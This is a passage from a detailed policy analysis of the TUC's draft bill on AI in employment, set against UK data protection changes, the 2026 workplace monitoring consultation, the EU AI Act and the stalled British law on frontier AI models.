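The Bill goes much further on discrimination. Under the Equality Act 2010, a claimant must prove facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination before the employer has to disprove it. Clause 29 removes that first stage for claims about AI. Once she alleges that the retailer discriminated by relying on the software, the tribunal must find in her favour unless the retailer shows that neither its managers nor the software discriminated. The clause is meant to stop claimants from losing because a system is opaque.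 It also means that an employer must disprove even a bare allegation, which could be very hard when the software is opaque.

An employer that cannot prove this has a defence if it did not create or modify the system, audited it for discrimination before using it for high-risk decisions, and had safeguards in place afterwards, including monitored steps to stop staff from using it in a discriminatory way. Under clause 40, the tribunal must consider whether the audit followed official guidance and technical standards, and whether an approved body had certified the system.

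The retailer could easily lose this defence. Clause 40 rules it out if the employer uses the system for a purpose not envisaged when the system was acquired, so the retailer would lose it if managers used software bought to plan training to choose whom to dismiss. The Bill also doesn't specify whether adjusting the weight given to each part of a score counts as modifying the system. The audit must cover "each stage" of the value chain, which clause 4 traces back to the acquisition of training data. A retailer with 400 staff cannot audit a supplier's training data unless the supplier cooperates. The Bill doesn't oblige suppliers to cooperate, so certification may be the only realistic route for most employers.

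When the defence succeeds, it can defeat the purpose of the reversed burden. In one of the notes' examples, a woman says a fully automated system often puts her on inferior projects because of her sex. Her employer cannot explain the pattern, but wins because it audited the system beforehand and reviews its effects every year. Clause 29 still allows claims against others in the supply chain, but only under parts of the Equality Act that do not deal with work. It is not obvious which of those parts would cover a software firm the woman has never dealt with.

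Clause 27 also protects individual managers, because an employee who relied "to any extent" on the AI is not personally liable for discrimination. In an example from the notes, a manager who weighed five factors, including the software's output, is not liable. A prejudiced manager would therefore have a reason to consult the software before acting.

The woman's claim for unfair dismissal is simpler. Clause 33 makes a dismissal automatically unfair if the main reason for it was "unfair reliance" on high-risk decision-making, and the employer must show that its reliance was fair. The tribunal looks at whether the employer assessed the risks, consulted staff, kept the register and answered requests. In an example from the notes, a dismissal is automatically unfair because the employer dismissed an employee after three misconduct warnings from software, before anyone had reconsidered the warnings.

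This protection starts on the first day of employment. When Allen and Masters were writing, most employees needed two years' service to claim unfair dismissal. The Employment Rights Act 2025 is due to cut that to six months from January 2027. Fewer people would then need clause 33, but the woman in this case would still need it because she has only about four months' service. The clause's wording could be a problem for her, because an employer's reason for dismissing someone is normally poor performance, not its own reliance on software. The example of the three warnings suggests that the drafters did not mean this to defeat a claim.

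### Where the drafting could fail

The most serious gap is in the right to an explanation, which an employer can refuse under clause 17 if providing one is not "reasonably practicable". The notes suggest that a retailer could sometimes rely on this exception after buying software so opaque that nobody can explain it. In one example, a man was never shown an advert for nursing jobs because of a tool that analysed more than a million people, and the employer could not practicably find out why. In another, a call centre worker who thinks the software always gives her difficult callers is entitled to an explanation, even though another company supplied the software. A tribunal would have to decide how closely the retailer's scores resemble each example, and the retailer would bear the burden of proof.

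Clause 18 then repeats the exception for human reconsideration. Read literally, this means an employer that cannot practicably explain a decision need not have anyone reconsider it, even though a manager could reassess the woman's work without understanding the software. The repetition is probably a copying error. The exception does not appear in the notes on clause 18, which treat reconsideration as something employers must offer, and another paragraph of the clause appears twice. But a court would start from the text, so Parliament would need to change it.

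The notes also suggest that a tribunal could recommend that an employer stop using a system if the employer cannot explain its main parameters. That would be a strong remedy for opaque systems, but a tribunal can make this recommendation only after finding a breach, and an employer that properly relies on the exception has not breached clause 17.

Most of the compensation limits read "£xx", for ministers to fill in later, so nobody can yet say whether breaking these rules would cost the retailer more than following them. The exception is clause 20, which caps the extra award against an employer that ignores a tribunal's recommendation at the highest fine under the Data Protection Act 2018 (£17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater). Clause 44's separate cap for ignoring a recommendation is blank.

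Clause 39 puts the duty to consult the union about AI in a new section 198C of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992, but the provision on complaints refers to sections 198A and 198B, which already exist and deal with redundancy consultation when a business changes hands. On a strict reading, the union could not complain to a tribunal that the retailer had failed to consult it. The notes don't address this. A judge might correct such an obvious error, and individual workers could still complain about the separate consultation under clause 15.

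### Objections and the drafters' answers

The law firm CMS warned of a "substantial (and human) administrative burden" in *Is the UK's "pro-innovation" approach to AI regulation sustainable?*. The burden looks manageable for one piece of software at one retailer, since the information the union must receive is almost the same as the contents of the WAIRA, but it grows with the number of tools. The notes also treat software that sets shift times from the weather or assembles project teams as high-risk. A store manager who asks a chatbot which of two shop assistants should get a warning has also made a decision with AI support. Under the current text, the retailer would need to complete a WAIRA and a month's consultation beforehand, or forbid managers from asking.

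When the Bill came out, those behind it responded to worries about cost and innovation. In *Draft law calls for protections at work when employers use AI* (2024), the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy stressed that employers could still use AI. It pointed to the audit defence, the help for very small firms and the regulatory sandbox. The TUC added that a clear law would give businesses certainty.

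The sandbox lets a developer test a system under the supervision of the Information Commissioner's Office, with agreed parts of the law suspended for a limited time. The TUC says this shows that the Bill will not inhibit innovation. That claim is too strong, because the sandbox does nothing for a retailer buying a finished product. The Bill would allow, but not require, ministers to exempt employers with fewer than ten staff from the WAIRA, the consultation with staff, the register, explanations, reconsideration and data-sharing, but not from the reversed burden of proof or clause 39.

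Ministers have also argued that data protection law already covers some of these issues. In June 2025 Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar duty to assess workplace AI. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Employment Rights Bill Probing Amendments* (2025) reproduces the government's reply, in which Baroness Jones cited employers' duties to tell workers about decisions based "solely" on automated processing and said ministers wanted to consult before legislating. Those duties would not help the woman in this case, because a manager made the final decision to dismiss her.

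Clause 31, the right to disconnect, would stop the retailer from requiring employees to answer messages outside their agreed hours, except in an emergency or under a collective or workforce agreement. Compensation could reach a day's pay for each day of breach. Lawyers also questioned this right. CMS called it "slightly incongruous", though it saw some justification in the way technology blurs work and home. Reed Smith, another law firm, noted that the right was not specific to AI and went further than Labour's plans. It thought the Bill unlikely to become law as drafted.

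The TUC included it because AI can intensify work. Its evidence to a parliamentary committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), cites a study of an American technology company whose staff took on more tasks and worked during more hours of the day after adopting AI tools. But clause 31 would not have helped them, because they did this voluntarily and the clause only restricts what an employer may require.

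### The Bill and the EU AI Act

Like the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the Bill concentrates on high-risk uses. The EU Act puts most of its duties on the companies that develop high-risk systems. They must manage risks, control the quality of their data and document how the system works before selling it. Employers that use a high-risk system must inform workers and their representatives beforehand, and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions. The Bill puts its duties on the employer and goes further on employment rights. The EU Act does not itself require an employer to seek agreement with a union, reverse the burden of proof in discrimination claims or make a dismissal automatically unfair.

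The EU is stricter on emotion recognition. Its Act bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical and safety reasons. Clause 21 of the Bill forbids the technology only in high-risk decisions that harm the worker or might reasonably be expected to, although the Minderoo Centre described the ban as "outright". The Bill would stop the retailer from using a camera's reading of a cashier's mood to lower her score. The retailer could probably still use the same camera to estimate the average mood of a shop, if no decision about an individual followed.

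The maximum EU fine for breaking the emotion ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *What might AI regulation in the UK workplace look like?*, a 2024 comparison by the law firm Linklaters. Under the Bill, a worker would instead have to bring a claim and ask for compensation. The EU's ban has applied since February 2025. The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those on employment by up to 16 months, so an employer with shops in Ireland would need to check the current timetable.

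### Replacing workers, and frontier models

No clause deals with replacing workers as such. If the retailer's directors replaced cashiers with automatic tills, the Bill would apply only if AI had supported that decision or picked which cashiers to dismiss.

The notes exclude a bottle factory that uses AI to set its monthly output, because this is not a decision about workers, but include a supermarket that uses AI to predict how many workers it needs. The retailer would therefore need a WAIRA and consultation if a forecast led it to cut posts. Staff could object to losing their jobs, since the Bill covers "all legitimate concerns and interests", but the retailer could still cut the posts after hearing their objections.

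In July 2026 the TUC still wanted the government to enact the Bill's provisions, but it made separate proposals on displacement. It called for a legal right to bargain over the introduction of new technology, more employer spending on training, a workforce plan for each sector in the government's industrial strategy, and stronger social security for people changing jobs. It also cited a King's College London study in which firms whose staff were highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5% on average, almost entirely in junior posts, though the Bill would not restrict a firm that simply stopped hiring junior staff.

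The Bill places no duties on developers of frontier models as developers. If the retailer's scoring software ran on such a model, the retailer would have to describe the model's place in the value chain and, to use the audit defence, examine how the developer trained it. Buyers who wanted that defence might push suppliers to disclose more. But the Bill contains none of the rules on model testing, theft and release that would be needed to address frontier risks. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

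## What has become of the two agendas in British law and policy

No British government has adopted the TUC's Bill, and none has passed the law on frontier developers that Labour promised in 2024.

The Conservatives had declined to legislate on either subject before the Bill appeared. In February 2024 Sunak's government decided against a general law on AI and asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, including fairness and transparency, in their own fields. This suited medicines or banking, which have strong regulators, much better than employment, where workers usually have to bring their own claims about dismissal or discrimination. The government accepted that developers of the most capable models might one day need binding rules. For employers, it planned guidance on using AI in recruitment.

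### Labour's promise on surveillance

Labour went into the 2024 election with a programme of employment reform called the Plan to Make Work Pay. Under it, an employer proposing to introduce surveillance technology would have to consult and negotiate, "with a view to agreement", with a trade union, or with elected staff representatives if there was no union. The plan described this as a minimum. The proposal was much narrower than the Bill because it included no right to an explanation or to human reconsideration, but it also covered surveillance that involves no AI.

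The Employment Rights Act 2025 carried out much of the plan. In his September speech to delegates, *TUC Congress 2026*, Nowak (2026) called it "the biggest upgrade to workers' rights in a generation". But the Act does not include the surveillance duty, as *Workplace surveillance technologies*, a guide to the reforms by the law firm Osborne Clarke, points out. Ministers mentioned a consultation to the House of Lords in June 2025 but did not open it until 13 months later.

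### Decisions by software alone

Parliament has changed one law that bears directly on algorithmic management. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which dealt with significant decisions that software makes alone, with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22 allowed these decisions only if a contract required them, another law authorised them or the person had explicitly consented. The new articles generally allow them if the organisation provides safeguards, and an employer can now rely on its own "legitimate interests" without needing consent.

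Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the employer must give the worker information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old Article already provided for most of this, though the right to information is now clearer. Workers have lost the general presumption against automated decisions. Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data, including health data. That rule would probably cover software that dismissed people on the basis of sickness records, but probably not software that cut a courier's shifts for slow deliveries.

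None of this applies if a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. The UK government accepts that a system meant to support managers can count as fully automated if their oversight is only token. The rules would therefore still apply if a manager approved every dismissal the software recommended without opening a file, but the worker would have to find out that the manager had done this. Article 22D lets ministers define meaningful involvement more precisely through regulations, so they could tighten or loosen the test without a new Act.

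### The 2026 consultation

The consultation on workplace monitoring technologies ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026 and covered England, Wales and Scotland. It concerned digital tools that collect, track, analyse or make decisions from data about workers, whether or not they use AI. This would include the simple absence software that might escape the Bill's definition of AI. The consultation's definition refers to workers, so it may not cover tools that sift job applications, whereas the Bill protects jobseekers.

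The government's case for acting is partly economic. It wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and argues that staff will accept new tools more readily if employers explain them and listen to concerns. It also says employers do not always understand existing law or apply it consistently. Some of its evidence is weak. The consultation cites research by the pollster Gallup linking employee engagement to business success, but there engagement means how committed people feel to their work. A firm can have committed staff without consulting them about software, and success may raise morale.

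The government proposed eight principles of good practice, covering purpose, transparency, worker voice, fairness, proportionality and privacy, human oversight, wellbeing, and accuracy. Some of its examples resemble the TUC's complaints. Under fairness, it suggests that employers check whether performance scores disadvantage part-time or disabled staff, as the dismissed shop worker in the retail example suspected. The three options differ in how far they would make employers follow the principles.

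Option A is a statutory code of practice with accompanying guidance. Breaking the code would not be unlawful in itself. But if a worker won a claim, for instance for unfair dismissal, and the tribunal found that the employer had unreasonably ignored the code, it could raise the compensation by up to 25%. Tribunals can do this only for codes that deal mainly with procedures for resolving disputes. That is probably why the consultation makes resolving disputes the primary aim, even though the code's principles are largely about introducing technology well.

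A code would give the least help to some of the people most exposed to automated management. The government acknowledges that many people who work through apps are not employees and cannot claim unfair dismissal. The shop worker, with only four months' service, would have to win a discrimination case under the existing burden of proof before the code could increase her compensation.

Option B is a legal duty to consult and negotiate, which would need an Act of Parliament. Regulations from 2004 already let 2% of the workforce request formal consultation arrangements, and safety law sometimes requires consultation, but neither routinely covers new monitoring software. A lighter version of the duty would require employers to provide information, invite comments and record how they had considered them. A stronger version, the only one that would keep Labour's promise, would set minimum consultation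 periods and require negotiation with a view to agreement. Under either version, the employer could go ahead without agreement. A tribunal could penalise a failure to consult but would probably not stop the employer from using the software.

Option C is guidance with no legal force. Birketts, another law firm, says the guidance could include sector-specific examples, case studies and toolkits. Ministers could revise it quickly, but they concede that it may not change the behaviour of employers who already fall short.

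The table compares the options with the Bill. The safeguards in Article 22C would continue to apply under all of them.

| | A: statutory code | B: legal duty | C: guidance | The TUC's Bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Systems covered | Monitoring tools, with or without AI | The same, perhaps only for higher-risk uses | Monitoring tools, with or without AI | AI that makes or supports high-risk decisions |
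| Consultation | Expected | Compulsory, perhaps with negotiation; no veto | Encouraged | Compulsory with staff and any recognised union; no veto |
| Explanation | Expected, but no new right | Information before introduction | Encouraged | Personal and in writing, on request, with an exception |
| Human review | Expected, but no new right | No individual right proposed | Encouraged | Right to reconsideration, on request |
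| Union access to data | None proposed | Information for consultation | None proposed | Data about members, normally anonymised |
| Enforcement | Up to 25% more compensation in another successful claim | Tribunal claim for failure to consult | None | Tribunal claims, reversed burden of proof in discrimination cases, automatic unfair dismissal |

Option B comes closest to the Bill on consultation, but even its stronger version would leave out most of the Bill's individual rights. If the retailer consulted properly and then dismissed the woman because of a bad score, she would have no claim under the duty.

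The government has also retreated from the promise itself. In 2024 Labour treated a duty to negotiate as the minimum, but in 2026 it is one of three options and ministers express no preference. They say that no intervention "remains a legitimate outcome" if the evidence does not show a clear problem. Unions will find it hard to show one, because workers often cannot tell what software their employer uses. The consultation will not settle how common the problem is either, since anyone could respond and people with strong views were more likely to do so.

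### The TUC's reply and the case against a duty

The TUC replied on 28 September. Adam Cantwell-Corn, now its policy lead on technology and AI, co-wrote the reply, having worked on the open letter at Connected by Data. The reply opens by quoting Labour's promise back to the government. It then argues that employers introduce monitoring without the consultation and negotiation that fair and effective adoption requires, and so lose their workers' trust and waste their expertise.

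The TUC presents consultation as a way to adopt AI successfully, which ministers also want. The argument is plausible, because a warehouse picker may know that a target doesn't allow for the time it takes to fetch a ladder. But the 2020 Prospect survey, which the TUC puts first, measures confidence, not how well the technology worked. Better evidence would compare errors, staff turnover and output a year after similar workplaces introduced the same software, some with negotiation and some without.

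The consultation sets out the main objections employers could raise to a legal duty. One is that employers rarely introduce monitoring all at once. They run pilots, install updates and switch on new features, so it may be unclear when they have to consult, and constant consultation would wear out managers and union reps. The Bill's yearly round of consultation deals with part of this, but the Bill would still need a clear rule for a supplier's mid-year update that changes how the software scores people.

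Parliament would also find it difficult to define monitoring. Under too broad a definition, a shop might have to negotiate over a new door pass, while too narrow a definition could let suppliers design products to fall just outside the law. Limiting the duty to tools that affect pay, discipline, dismissal or the allocation of work would exclude the door pass, but it would also exempt intrusive monitoring that an employer claims not to use for decisions.

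Small firms may have no personnel department and no union to consult, so a duty could cost them more in proportion to their size. The Bill's optional exemption for the smallest employers would not cover union consultation. The government also worries that long negotiations would delay useful technology. A fixed period would limit the delay, and the Bill's one month seems short compared with the time a large employer normally takes to choose and install such a system.

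The government does not appear to have published its response by early December 2026. Birketts expects the response to set out whether ministers will intervene, which model they prefer and a timetable.

### New ministers and new departments

By the time the consultation closed, Andy Burnham had become Prime Minister. The Department for Business and Trade had launched the consultation, working with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but by September the two had been combined into the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister who had co-signed the consultation's foreword, was by then writing from the Cabinet Office and had a seat at the cabinet table.

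The consultation ran until its planned closing date, and there is no sign that the new government has dropped any of the three options. But the reorganisation has given the Prime Minister more direct oversight of frontier AI than of AI at work. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance now reports directly to Burnham. Its remit includes growth and public services as well as risk, so it could take up employment, though Narayan did not mention monitoring at work.

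### The promised law on frontier models

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July repeated the aim but did not include a bill. In 2025 ministers began talking about a broader bill, also covering copyright, for a later session of Parliament.

By the autumn of 2026 ministers were still undecided. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, that the government was still considering "the full range of potential interventions". Two weeks later *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

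In his 12 October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but put more weight on expertise. He compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison also supports his critics, because an Act of Parliament let those inspectors enter a mill without its owner's agreement, while the AI Security Institute still depends on the companies' consent.

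Narayan's statement the same day described what the government was doing without a frontier law. Officials had been working with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's pre-release access to new models, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in government software across 18 departments. Ministers were also planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

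The nearest thing to legislation was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, which is meant to protect services such as health, energy and drinking water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation with industry to follow. The amendment could produce useful information about failures, but the bill is aimed at operators of essential services and their suppliers, and it would not require developers to have frontier models tested before release.

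*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to gain access to models, require incident reports or halt deployment. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the institute's. It recommended a package of measures, including an international convention and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

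Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected a law of this kind on 6 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty and feared that Britain could lose access to frontier models. Corbett (2026) quotes him in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called that week for testing before release to become the norm.

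Reynolds has a point about jurisdiction. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, and a British law could not stop them from training a model there. But as Byrne replied, Parliament can still set conditions for selling AI in Britain. The EU has done this for the most capable general-purpose models, and American developers kept selling there after its rules began to apply in August 2025. The EU is a much larger market, though, and a company might stop selling in Britain rather than comply.

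Constantin also cites a report in *The Guardian* that officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created. If they are right, the risk to the institute's access has become a reason not to pass the law that would secure it. The government hopes to make progress through international agreement instead, and Burnham has made AI a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

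These arguments about foreign developers do not apply to algorithmic management. The retailer's staff are in Britain, so Parliament can regulate how it treats them wherever the software comes from. The obstacles to regulation are the cost to employers and the government's wish for rapid adoption of AI.

By December 2026, the frontier agenda had produced institutions but no law binding developers, and the workplace agenda had produced neither an institution nor a law of its own. The one legal change directly relevant to AI at work, a change to data protection law, had made most fully automated decisions easier to justify. Ministers had legislated on other uses of AI. Labour's manifesto promised a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes in the same sentence as its frontier rules, and Narayan said he was proud to have been the minister who banned the use of AI to make intimate images without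 consent. That law was easier to pass because it deals with a specific harm and mostly with offenders within reach of British courts.

### What the TUC asks for now

Without a new law, the TUC has put more effort into bargaining. In the year to its September 2026 Congress, it worked on AI with hundreds of reps, officers and senior leaders, ran a forum on collective bargaining and set up a pilot project with nine education unions. An agreement with an employer can include the same protections as the Bill, such as explanations and human review, without waiting for Parliament. But a union can win one only where it has enough members and influence.

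The TUC also wants the government to use its power as a buyer. Under its "worker first" AI strategy, as reported by the start-up news site TechRound, public bodies would draw on workers' views before approving new systems, schools and hospitals would buy collectively to get better terms, and public contracts would guarantee fair labour standards. Ministers could probably do much of this without a new Act. For example, if a hospital's contract required the supplier to explain how its rostering software works, staff would get information that they would otherwise need the Bill to obtain.

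Individual unions have pressed other demands. A Communication Workers Union motion to Congress, listed by the TUC as "AI for the benefit of workers and society", criticised the government's AI policy. According to *TUC Congress 2026* (2026), from the National Union of Journalists (NUJ), delegates strongly supported the union's call for a 6% windfall tax on large technology companies to revive the news industry. The tax would redistribute some of the money these companies make, but it would not change how employers use AI.

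It is unclear whether the TUC has taken a position on frontier or existential risk since the open letter of 2023. None of the demands described here concerns dangerous capabilities, the theft of models or the loss of human control. Better protection for whistleblowers, one item on the Commons committee's list, does fall within the unions' normal work. An engineer who believes a model is unsafe and a worker who objects to monitoring software may both lose their jobs for speaking up.
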